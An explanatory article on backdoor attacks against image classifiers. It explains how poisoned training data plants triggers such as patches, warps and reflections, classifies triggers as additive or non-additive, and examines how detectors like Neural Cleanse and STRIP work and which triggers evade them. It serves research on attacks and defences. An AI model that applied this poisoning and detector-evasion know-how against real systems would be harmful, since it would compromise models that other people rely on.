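# Additive and non-additive triggers in backdoor attacks on image classifiers

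## How a backdoor is planted in an image classifier

A backdoor attack makes an image classifier return a label that the attacker chose in advance when an image carries a particular trigger, such as a small sticker or a change of colour. The classifier still labels ordinary images correctly. The term comes from software security. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares such a model to an operating system with hidden code that accepts a secret password. The system works normally for anyone without the password, so ordinary use does not reveal the intrusion.

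### Classifiers, training data and labels

An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixels of an image x and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". A neural network does this by computing a probability for every label and returning the most probable one. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, often millions of numbers learned in training. The developer collects images and labels each one correctly. A training algorithm then uses a loss function to measure the mismatch between the network's output and these labels, and adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. The labels are its only information about what the images show, so if someone has labeled frogs as trucks, it fits the weights to those labels too.

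Given an image x with correct label y, a backdoored model f must output f(x) = y when the image is clean and f(T(x)) = t when it carries the trigger, where T is the function that applies the trigger and t is the target label. T may add a pattern to the image or transform the image itself. Developers usually test a model on images that were kept out of training and carry no trigger, so they check whether f(x) = y but not whether f(T(x)) = t.

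Most of the experiments use a few public datasets:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, ten classes with about 6,000 training images each.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles, only 32 by 32 pixels, ten classes with 5,000 training images each.
- GTSRB: photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, of which some papers use a part.
- CelebA: about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with annotations for attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses.
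- ImageNet: more than a million photographs, in its usual version (ImageNet-1K) sorted into 1,000 classes.

### BadNets

The standard recipe comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. In their experiments on MNIST it ran as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a target label and a trigger. Gu and colleagues used either one bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, after checking that this corner is always dark in the original images.
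2. The attacker picks a random share of the training images and stamps the trigger on a copy of each.
3. The attacker gives the copies false labels and puts them into the training set beside the originals. In the single-target version of the attack, stamped copies of one chosen digit receive the target label, which is that of another digit.
4. The attacker trains the network on the clean and the stamped images together.

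Training on the poisoned data then plants the backdoor. Suppose the attack is meant to turn a 1 into a 5. The training set now holds thousands of 1s labeled 1 and some stamped 1s labeled 5, and only the bright pixel separates the two groups, so weights that detect the pixel reduce the loss on both. In the first layer of the trained networks, Gu and colleagues found filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

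"BadNets" reports results for the single-pixel attack on all 90 pairs of source and target digits. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and at most 0.09% of the stamped images did not receive the attacker's label.

The researchers then moved to American traffic signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three networks labelled between 90% and 94% of the stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and one of the networks labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, close to the 90.0% of the network without a backdoor. But in the network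 with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe most attacks: the poisoning rate, the clean accuracy and the attack success rate. Take a training set of 50,000 images in ten classes. The attacker puts a patch in the corner of 2,500 of them and changes their labels to "truck". The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered or relabelled:

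2,500 / 50,000 = 5%

(An attacker who added 2,500 stamped copies and kept the originals, as in BadNets, would reach 2,500 / 52,500, or 4.8%.)

The developer trains a model on this set and tests it on 10,000 new images, 1,000 from each class. The test results that follow are invented, to show the arithmetic. Without the patch, the model labels 9,430 of the 10,000 images correctly. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on test images without the trigger:

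9,430 / 10,000 = 94.3%

Next comes the patch. The 1,000 trucks stay out of this test, because a truck that the model labels "truck" is no evidence of a backdoor. Of the 9,000 other images, 8,910 now come out as "truck". The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the target label:

8,910 / 9,000 = 99.0%

Papers differ on whether the attack success rate should include test images that already belong to the target class, in this case trucks. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) leaves them out, while the formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over all test images. The choice hardly matters for a strong attack, but it does for a failed one. A faultless model with no backdoor would score 0% with trucks excluded and 10% with them included, because a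 tenth of the test images are trucks.

Measured values seem similar to the invented ones. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18, a widely used network, on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, its clean accuracy was 94.7%. With BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, clean accuracy was 94.5% and the attack success rate was 100%. At 0.3%, or 150 of the 50,000 images, the success rate was still 100% and clean accuracy matched that of the model trained without an attack. Turner and colleagues found the attack very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15%. An attack that uses a visible patch and changed labels therefore needs a much lower poisoning rate than the 5% used in many experiments.

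### What the attacker controls

A data-poisoning attacker can alter the training data but not the training process. Chen and colleagues studied a weak attacker of this kind, who knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training set. Their example was an insider on the team that collects photographs for a face-recognition system. About 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000 were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. They also showed that the trigger can be a physical object, such as a particular pair of reading glasses that makes the system identify the wearer as somebody else.

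A training-controlling attacker trains the model and hands it over. In the BadNets setting, a customer sends the network design and the data to an outside firm, gets back a set of weights, and accepts them if the accuracy on private test images is high enough. The firm can add images, change the training settings or write weights by hand. In some MNIST runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the number of images per step before the training converged. Researchers now often use the BadNets recipe as a plain data-poisoning attack.

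An attacker who controls training can also carry out attacks that are impossible with poisoned data alone. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2023) describes several in which the attacker optimises the trigger and the weights together. Success rates from such experiments don't indicate how well an attacker could do by only adding images to a public dataset.

A backdoor may survive when someone downloads a trained model and retrains it for a new task. Gu and colleagues started with a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, but 61.6% of those with the original trigger. In a similarly retrained network without a backdoor, the trigger changed accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

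The attacker also chooses which wrong label the model should give. Wu and colleagues note that most attacks are all-to-one, meaning that every triggered image is assigned the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the image's true class. Gu and colleagues trained a network to label each triggered digit as the next one, so that a 3 was classified as a 4. This is harder because the network must still recognize the digit to give the right target label. Its average error on triggered images was 0.56%.

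### Clean-label attacks

Changing labels leaves evidence in the training set, because anyone who looks at a frog labelled "truck" can see the mistake. Turner and colleagues showed that such images are easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to check a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which they had poisoned. Among the 300 or so images whose labels fitted worst, about 20 were poisoned, and several were so plainly mislabelled that a person would notice.

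In a clean-label attack, every altered training image keeps its correct label. The attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target class, such as trucks if the target is "truck". Simply adding the trigger mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues stamped the BadNets patch on a quarter of the target-class images in CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognise a truck by its shape, so learning to detect the patch does little to reduce the training loss.

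To fix this, they made the trucks harder to recognise before adding the patch. In one version, they used an image-generating network to move each picture part of the way towards another class. In another, they added an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels calculated to mislead a separately trained classifier. A person still sees a truck, but the patch is now the easier clue for the network. With adversarial perturbations, 75 altered images were enough for a success rate above 50% on half of the classes. Without the patch, the loss on the altered images stayed high throughout training, which indicates that the network was classifying them by the patch.

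In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) only added a faint brightness ramp, rising from one side of the image to the other, to 30% of the MNIST training images of the target digit. This is about 1,800 images, or 3% of the whole training set. Clean-label papers often give the poisoned share of one class, which is higher than the share of the whole set that other poisoning papers usually give. At test time, the same ramp made the classifier label 71% of the other digits as 2 when 2 was the target, but only 49% as 7 when 7 was the target. A stronger ramp at test time raised these figures to 92% and 87%.

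The method probably looks more effective on MNIST than it is in general. MNIST digits stand on a plain dark background, where a network can easily detect a ramp. For the busier images of GTSRB, Barni and colleagues had to switch to a pattern of stripes, and they averaged their success rates over only the seven classes that were easiest to attack.

### Why attackers hide the trigger

Correct labels do little to hide an attack if the trigger is easy to see. A person can still tell what a patched picture shows, but Wu and colleagues point out that the same patch in many pictures with the same label can arouse suspicion. A developer who notices the patch can delete those pictures before training. Chen and colleagues add that an outsider who discovers the trigger can use the backdoor too, which gives the attacker another reason to hide it.

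Developers can also run automatic detectors, which look for traces of a backdoor in the training data or in the model. These may catch an attack that people can't see. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces of ten attacks in the pixels, in the network's internal activations, and in its weights and channels, and found that no family of attack was inconspicuous in all three. For example, on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, the mean squared change to the pixels from WaNet, which warps the image slightly, was about a quarter of that from BadNets. But WaNet's trigger had nearly three times as large an effect on the most strongly affected channel of the last convolutional layer. WaNet's poisoned images also separated less cleanly from clean images inside the network than those of BadNets did.

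Most evaluations of backdoor defences have used changed labels and simple, visible patches, according to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while ImageNet-1K appeared in about 20% of the papers. When Abad and colleagues repeated some of the tests with harder datasets and stealthier attacks, the defences did substantially worse than in their published results. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues similarly reports that many classical tools for cleaning training data or reconstructing a trigger work against a patch that is the same in every image, but work poorly when the trigger changes from one image to the next. A high detection rate against BadNets is therefore weak evidence that a detector would find a backdoor whose trigger is a warp or a colour shift.

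## What makes a trigger additive or non-additive

An additive trigger is a set of pixel values that the attacker chooses before seeing any image, such as a small white square patch. The attacker uses the same values for every image, and adds them to the image, blends them in or pastes them over one part. A non-additive trigger is a rule, also chosen in advance, for calculating new pixels from the old ones. A warp that moves everything half a pixel to the left is an example. The changes it makes depend on the image. The difference between the two types shows in the residual, which is the triggered image minus the original, pixel by pixel.

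### The formulas

As before, x is the original image and T(x) the triggered one. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and t is a fixed pattern of the same size as the image. The simplest additive trigger is a sum:

T(x) = x + t

Barni and colleagues used this form. Their brightness ramp has the value jΔ/w in column j of an image w columns wide, where Δ is the strength. With Δ = 30 on an MNIST digit, which is 28 columns wide, the ramp adds about one brightness level at the left edge and 30 at the right. Their stripes for traffic signs follow a sine wave, Δ sin(2πjf/w), with Δ = 20 and f = 6, so six light and dark cycles cross the image. The residual is t in every image, except where a pixel would go past the end of the scale, as when adding 30 to a pixel of 240 gives only 255.

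Blending weakens the image as it adds the pattern:

T(x) = (1 − α)x + αt

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. Chen and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty cartoon or a picture of random noise into photographs of faces. They found that as α rises, the attack succeeds more often but people notice the pattern more easily. The attacker can therefore use a small α in the training images, which somebody might inspect, and a larger one at test time.

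A patch needs a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel:

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the image where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. The mask of a BadNets patch has ones in a corner and zeros everywhere else. If m equals α at every pixel, the formula becomes blending. Chen and colleagues also used a case in between, a pair of sunglasses covering only part of the face. They blended the glasses into the training photographs at α = 0.2, which made them hard to spot, and used α = 1 at test time, which imitates a person wearing real glasses.

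All of these are special cases of a linear transformation with a fixed pattern added:

T(x) = Lx + b

Here L is a matrix, a square table of weights that makes each new pixel a weighted sum of old pixels, and b is a fixed pattern. For a plain sum, L leaves the image alone and b = t. For a masked patch, L multiplies each pixel by 1 − m, and b = m ⊙ t. A contrast change fits the formula too, because it multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey. A warp makes fuller use of the matrix by mixing neighbouring pixels. For a row of four pixels, a half-pixel shift to the left is:

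- new pixel 1 = ½ pixel 1 + ½ pixel 2
- new pixel 2 = ½ pixel 2 + ½ pixel 3
- new pixel 3 = ½ pixel 3 + ½ pixel 4
- new pixel 4 = pixel 4, which has no neighbour on the right

The residual of a transformation Lx + b is (L − I)x + b, where I is the identity matrix. This residual is the same for all images only if L = I, in which case the transformation is the sum x + t, with t = b.

A non-additive trigger can be linear. Shifting an image is one example, because shifting two images and adding the results gives the same picture as adding the images and shifting the sum. This holds for any warp that moves pixels the same way in every image, if we ignore rounding. Other non-additive triggers are non-linear, such as gamma correction, which brightens or darkens an image by raising its pixel values to a power.

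The most general form is a function that the attacker trains:

T(x) = G(x)

G is a neural network that takes an image and returns a triggered version of it. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, trained one to give any photograph the look of a sunset. The change such a network makes to a pixel usually can't be written as a short formula.

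### An example with four pixels

The table gives the residuals that five triggers produce in two rows of four pixels, A = (40, 80, 120, 160) and its mirror image B = (160, 120, 80, 40).

| Trigger | Residual in A | Residual in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (0, 0, 30, 0) | (0, 0, +30, 0) | (0, 0, +30, 0) | (0, 0, +30, 0) |
| Paste the value 150 over the third pixel | (0, 0, +30, 0) | (0, 0, +70, 0) | (0, 0, +50, 0) |
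| Blend in 20% of a flat grey of 100 | (+12, +4, −4, −12) | (−12, −4, +4, +12) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Shift by half a pixel | (+20, +20, +20, 0) | (−20, −20, −20, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Multiply by 1.1 | (+4, +8, +12, +16) | (+16, +12, +8, +4) | (+10, +10, +10, +10) |

Only the sum leaves the same residual in both rows. Someone with many pairs of clean and triggered images could average the residuals to recover the pattern.

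The same method finds nothing for the half-pixel shift because the two residuals cancel. The shift brightens A, where the pixels get lighter from left to right, and darkens B, where they get darker. More generally, the average residual of a linear transformation is the change it makes to the average image. The average of A and B is a row of 100s, which the shift leaves unchanged. Multiplying by 1.1 gives an average residual of +10, but so would adding 10 to every pixel.

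However, an average of zero doesn't prove that a trigger is non-additive. The grey blend also averages to zero, because its pattern happens to equal the average image. A blended cartoon would average to α times the difference between the cartoon and the average image, and the cartoon would probably be recognisable in the result.

The grey blend is also awkward because it turns A into (52, 84, 116, 148), the same result as cutting A's contrast around 100 by a fifth. Likewise, darkening an image to 90% of its brightness is the same as blending in 10% black. So for some changes of brightness and contrast, whether a trigger counts as additive depends only on how we describe it.

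A shift is a clearer case. The first pixel is 40 in both A and a third row, C = (40, 40, 40, 40), but the shift changes it to 60 in A and leaves it at 40 in C. No fixed mask and pattern can do this, because they treat each pixel without regard to its neighbours.

### Two published definitions

Wu and colleagues divide data poisoning into four steps. The attacker generates a trigger (g₁), selects the training images to poison (g₂), fuses the trigger with those images (g₃) and sets the target label (g₄). In their notation,

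poisoned image = g₃(g₁(ε), g₂(D)), poisoned label = g₄(y)

where D is the clean training set, y is the original label and ε is what the attacker makes the trigger from. They place the division between additive and non-additive triggers in the fusion step. An additive trigger is one that the attacker combines with the image in a weighted sum, with weights α and 1 − α, and they say that most existing triggers are of this kind. A non-additive trigger comes from a transformation of the image. Their examples fall into two groups: changes of colour, style or attribute, such as a different age, expression or makeup on a face, and spatial changes, such as the warp in WaNet.

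The two weights in the weighted sum must be greater than zero and add up to one, so the formula covers blending but, strictly speaking, excludes the plain sum x + t and an opaque patch. Wu and colleagues presumably mean to include these, since their claim that most triggers are additive would be hard to defend without them.

They also call a trigger sample-agnostic if its residual is the same in every image, and sample-specific if it is not. Their suggestion that a linear fusion function makes a trigger sample-agnostic is wrong for blending, because the residual, α(t − x), depends on x. By this test, even the Hello Kitty attack is sample-specific. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, avoid the problem by comparing triggers instead of residuals. They treat the trigger in a blending attack as the pattern t, which is the same for every image.

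Cheng and colleagues propose a definition with no reference to how the attacker combines trigger and image. They call a backdoor attack a "feature space trojan" if the difference between T(x) and x is not constant. Any trigger at all can be written as a sum,

T(x) = x + r(x), where r(x) = T(x) − x

so the plus sign tells us nothing about the attack, and it is reasonable to ask whether r(x) changes with the image. But r(x) also changes for a pasted patch. Its residual is m ⊙ (t − x), because the patch hides whatever was there before. In the table, pasting the value 150 added 30 to row A and 70 to row B. By this definition, then, the BadNets patch is a feature-space attack, and so is blending.

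Cheng and colleagues accept this consequence, and write that existing pixel-space attacks are all instances of their definition. The definition is therefore poorly suited to distinguishing a patch from a change of style. The two differ in why the residual varies. With a patch, the mask and pattern specify everything the attacker added, and the residual varies only because the patch covers different pixels, whereas a change of style has no fixed pattern.

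They also warn that a badly designed transformation, such as one whose residual is a linear combination of the inputs, is likely to be easy to see and to defend against. The half-pixel shift and any fixed warp have such a residual. But a linear residual does not necessarily make a trigger easy to see. Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet, which uses a fixed warp, changed the pixels much less than a BadNets patch did.

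### Reflections

Some attacks add a pattern that looks like a natural part of the photograph. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, imitated the reflection that appears when someone takes a picture through a window. Their attack, called ReFool, computes

T(x) = x + x_R ∗ k

where x_R is a second photograph, and ∗ k means that a filter k, known as a kernel, processes that photograph before the attacker adds it. They used three kernels, each modelled on the physics of glass:

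- If the reflected objects and the main subject are equally sharp, k is a single number between 0.05 and 0.4 that makes the reflection fainter.
- If the reflection is out of focus, k blurs it.
- If the glass is thick, it reflects the light twice, and k produces two copies a few pixels apart.

The reflected pictures came from a public photo collection. To choose them, Liu and colleagues added 200 candidates to training images, trained a model, and counted how many test images each candidate made the model assign to the target class. They then kept the most effective candidates and repeated the process. The resulting clean-label attack succeeded at least 75% of the time with less than 3.3% of the training data poisoned.

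ReFool is additive, despite its natural look. The kernel changes only the reflection, not the main photograph, so the residual doesn't depend on x. The residual still varies, because the attacker picks a different reflection for each image. The definition by Cheng and colleagues doesn't distinguish a trigger that varies between images from one that depends on the image.

### Noise made for each image

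The hardest attacks to classify use a network that looks at the image, produces a pattern for it, and then adds that pattern.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses the masked-patch formula, but a generator network makes the pattern from the image. The attacker controls training and trains the generator and the classifier together, so that an image with its own pattern gets the target label but an image with a pattern made for another image keeps its correct label. An extra loss term penalises the generator for giving different images similar patterns. Nguyen and Tran report that without this term, the generator makes the same pattern for every image.

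In the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, images with their own pattern received the target label 99.3% of the time. With a pattern borrowed from another image, the classifier still labeled 88.2% of them correctly, compared with 94.7% of clean images. On GTSRB, the figure for borrowed patterns was 96.8%. The pattern by itself therefore mostly fails to activate the backdoor, which makes it very different from an ordinary patch and closer to a warp. Adding the residual from row A's half-pixel shift to row B gives (180, 140, 100, 40), a brighter version of B rather than a shifted one. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) accordingly lists the input-aware attack as non-additive, together with WaNet and semantic replacement.

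Li and colleagues made a similar attack, ISSBA, for an attacker who can only poison data. It is based on steganography, which means hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network hides a short text in each image, such as the name of the target label, while a decoder network learns to read it back. The encoder also learns to keep the image looking the same. The attacker then gives the encoded images the target label. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of a set of 100,000 ImageNet photographs this way.

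Li and colleagues call the result additive noise, and later papers describe such encoders similarly. In *GhostEncoder* (2023), an encoder produces a residual image that the attacker lays over the clean one, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) writes the poisoned image as x + G(x). But as we saw, any transformation can be written that way. The encoder hides the same text in every image, using different pixels to encode it each time.

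The third attack, *LIRA* by Doan, Lao and colleagues, also computes x + g(x), and it limits the change to any pixel to ε. The attacker trains g together with the classifier, and the residuals end up between 1/1000 and 1/200 of the size of the image. Doan and colleagues say the formula makes LIRA a perturbation-based attack, unlike WaNet, which is based on warping. The limit keeps the change small, but it doesn't separate noise from warping, because a warp that changes no pixel by more than ε would fit the same formula.

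It seems best to treat these three as mixed cases. The last operation is an addition, but the attacker has nothing to add until the network has processed the image. Using their four steps, Wu and colleagues note that dependence on the image can enter when the attacker generates the trigger as well as during fusion. One of their examples is an attack that traces the edges in a photograph and fills them in with a colour chosen in advance, so the position of the colour depends on the photograph.

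### Colour

A colour change can be additive or non-additive, depending on the numbers used to describe colour. Images normally store red, green and blue (RGB) values. If the attacker adds 20 to every red value and subtracts 10 from every blue value, the residual is the same for all images, so the trigger is purely additive, like the ramp.

Now suppose the attacker works in HSV, which describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. The attacker raises the value of every pixel by 20 and leaves hue and saturation unchanged. An orange pixel (200, 100, 50) becomes (220, 110, 55), so its residual is (+20, +10, +5). A grey pixel (100, 100, 100) becomes (120, 120, 120), so its residual is (+20, +20, +20). The rule adds a constant in HSV, but the change in RGB depends on the pixel's original colour.

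The same happens in LUV, a colour system designed so that equal steps look about equally large to people. Its coordinates are a non-linear function of RGB, so a constant step in LUV becomes a varying step in RGB. But if a colour system's coordinates are fixed weighted sums of red, green and blue, a constant step stays constant when we convert it back to RGB.

### Other ways to classify triggers

Both additive and non-additive triggers can be obvious or hard to notice. Among additive triggers, a yellow Post-it on a stop sign is obvious, while the faint ramp is hard to notice. Among non-additive triggers, a slight warp may escape notice, but some image filters make obvious changes. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph that an Instagram filter has turned grey.

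Whether a trigger is semantic also doesn't determine whether it is additive. Wu and colleagues call a trigger semantic if it is an object or attribute that people would recognise, such as a racing stripe on a car. The attacker can find photographs that already contain such cars and change only the labels. The residual is then zero, so the distinction between additive and non-additive doesn't apply. If the attacker edits the photographs instead, the trigger can be additive, such as sunglasses pasted onto a face, or non-additive, such as a change that makes the face look older.

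The distinction between additive and non-additive triggers is different from the one between fixed and varying triggers, though the two are easy to confuse. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that draws a random pattern for each image and puts it in one of several places. This trigger is additive because the draw doesn't depend on the image. A warp can apply one fixed rule to all images and still be non-additive, because the residual it leaves depends on the image.

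Tao and colleagues sort eleven attacks differently, by which measure of the change the attacker keeps small. Patches and the input-aware attack limit the number of changed pixels. WaNet and ISSBA limit the overall size of the change, while Blended, ReFool and Barni and colleagues' stripes limit the largest change to any pixel. Photo filters and style changes can alter the pixels a great deal, so Tao and colleagues measure them in feature space, meaning the internal activations of a network. This puts WaNet's warp in the same class as ISSBA's hidden noise, whereas Wu and colleagues' division would group it with the filters. The classes help decide how large a change to search for, but two attacks in the same class may work quite differently.

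## How standard detectors search for a backdoor, and what they assume

A defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the target label, so a detector has to look for a side effect of the backdoor. Which methods are possible depends on what the defender has. The buyer of a finished model has its weights and perhaps a few thousand clean images. A company that trains its own network on downloaded images also has the training set, including any poisoned images. The operator of a running system sees each new image as it arrives. The best-known detectors date from 2018 and 2019, when most published triggers were patches or other fixed patterns, and each relies on a property these triggers share.

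### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) examines the finished model. It uses a form of trigger inversion, which is a search by optimisation for a change to the input that forces the model to output a given label. Making a normal classifier call every image a truck requires changing a large part of each image, but if a backdoor responds to a 4 by 4 patch, changing 16 pixels is enough. The defender therefore looks for a label that can be forced with an unusually small change.

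For each label t, the defender takes a set of clean images x and solves

minimise over m and p: ℓ(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ|m|

The input to f is the masked patch formula from the previous section, with a mask m and a pattern p. The loss ℓ, averaged over the images, is small when the model gives them the label t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, so an opaque 4 by 4 patch has size 16. λ sets how heavily a large mask is penalised. The optimiser changes the mask and the pattern in small steps that reduce the total, while the model's weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern still forces the label on more than 99% of the images. The implementation in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) keeps λ at 0.02, runs 300 steps per label and adds a small penalty for differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours compact shapes.

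This gives one mask per label. Suppose that the masks for a ten-class model have these invented sizes:

12, 52, 55, 56, 59, 61, 64, 65, 66, 68

The median is 60. The distances from the median are 48, 8, 5, 4, 1, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 5. The anomaly index of a label is

|mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. For the two smallest masks this gives:

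- mask of 12: (60 − 12) / (1.4826 × 5) = 6.5
- mask of 52: (60 − 52) / (1.4826 × 5) = 1.1

Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. In this example they would flag the first label, and any mask larger than about 45 would pass. Medians work better here than averages because the first label's mask size of 12 inflates the standard deviation. The standard deviation of the ten sizes is 15.4, mostly because of that mask, which would put the first label only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

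Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four with small white squares and two with larger triggers that an attacker had optimised for the network. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. The search also flagged 23 clean labels in a face recogniser with 1,283 identities, which is about what chance would produce, since roughly 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. For the white squares, the search recovered the trigger in the right place, though often with a few pixels missing.

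Neural Cleanse needs the trigger to be small compared with the change needed to make the model predict a clean label. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32 by 32 traffic signs, detection failed once it exceeded 14 by 14 pixels. The method also needs most labels to be clean, and it failed on the same dataset when more than 8 of the 43 labels each had a backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes the procedure as a search for the smallest adversarial patch, meaning a patch that misleads a classifier whether or not it has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse therefore works only if such patches are large in clean models and small in backdoored ones, which is not always the case. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a recovered CIFAR-10 trigger that looks like an airplane and makes the model predict "airplane". The optimiser can also get stuck on a poor solution and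 miss an ordinary patch.

Even a purely additive trigger can defeat the search if it covers the image. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), Li, Zhai and colleagues made the trigger a universal adversarial perturbation, a single noise pattern calculated to mislead a classifier on most images. After they repaired two such models with Neural Cleanse, the attack success rate was still 100% in both. They suspect that noise is much harder for the optimiser to reconstruct than a compact square.

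The formula may not even be able to express a non-additive trigger, as with the half-pixel shift in the previous section. The optimiser still returns a mask, but that mask probably makes the images look like trucks, as it would for a clean label. If the mask's size is 52, the detector passes the backdoored model.

Some colour changes fit the formula but need a large mask. Blending 20% of a flat colour into a 32 by 32 image takes a mask of 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels, for a total size of 205. That is slightly larger than the mask for a 14 by 14 patch, which has a size of 196 and was the largest patch that Wang and colleagues could reliably detect on images of this size.

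The search can still succeed by luck. In one model with an optimised trigger, Wang and colleagues recovered a mask of size 311, although the real trigger had a size of 3,481 and was in a different place. A network that has learned to respond to a warp might likewise respond to a small patch that the attacker never used.

### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks images one at a time as they reach a running model. The defender needs some clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. In one demonstration, Gao and colleagues blended a handwritten 8 with other digits, and the model's prediction changed from blend to blend. When they added the trigger for the label 7, a small square, to the corner of the 8 and blended it with the same digits, the model predicted 7 every time.

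To measure this, the defender blends the incoming image with N clean images, typically 100, and computes the entropy of each prediction:

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to label i. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one label, 1 if it is split evenly between two, and 3.3 if it is split evenly among ten. The defender averages H over the N blends and rejects the image if the average is too low. Clean images are enough to set the threshold. In one CIFAR-10 model, their average entropy had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 would reject about 1% of them.

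The formula doesn't quite match the explanation, because it measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, not whether its answers differ between blends. If the model were certain that one blend was a 3 and another a 5, both would add zero. In practice, blending two pictures usually makes the model less certain, which is presumably why the method still works.

With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, Gao and colleagues missed none of 2,000 triggered images on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They missed 1.85% on MNIST with the square trigger, although they write that the miss rate was always below 1%. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough for the check and took about 6 milliseconds.

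STRIP doesn't need the trigger to be small. When Gao and colleagues blended the Hello Kitty cartoon over whole CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency, every triggered image still had lower entropy than every clean one, though the margin was thin. The highest entropy among triggered images was 0.0024, and the lowest among clean images was 0.0035.

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image and survives blending with other images. Gao and colleagues tested a backdoor that responded to the trigger in images from seven CIFAR-10 classes but mostly ignored it in images of ships and trucks. The entropies of triggered and clean images still differed as groups, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold. The team concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such attacks.

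To see what blending does to a non-additive trigger, take a triggered image T(x) and a clean image z, mixed half and half. If the trigger is a sum, the result is

½(x + t) + ½z = ½(x + z) + ½t

With an additive trigger, STRIP's blend is the ordinary blend of the two pictures plus the attacker's pattern at half strength. If the trigger is a fixed warp W, the result is ½W(x) + ½z, whereas a fully warped blend would be ½W(x) + ½W(z). A network that has learned to respond to a warp across the whole image may not respond when only one of the blended pictures is warped. Its predictions would then be as uncertain as for a clean image, and STRIP would miss the trigger. The same could happen with a change of style, since only one of the two pictures has the style. STRIP might well catch an even tint, which is closer to the additive case because half of the tint remains everywhere.

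### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, try to disable a backdoor without first establishing that one exists. So this is a repair method, though papers often test it alongside detectors. It builds on an observation from BadNets, that triggered images activate some neurons which stay nearly idle on clean ones. The defender needs the model and some clean images, and proceeds as follows:

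1. Run the clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure the accuracy on clean images.
3. Repeat until the accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as 4 percentage points.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network, which means training it a little longer on clean images.

The defender usually starts by removing neurons that no input activates. The next neurons removed are those that only the trigger activates, which disables the backdoor. After that, the defender starts to remove neurons necessary for classification.

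Liu and colleagues tested the first three steps against three attacks. The attacks' success rates fell from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign recogniser triggered by a Post-it. They added the fine-tuning because an attacker who knows about pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that handle clean images.

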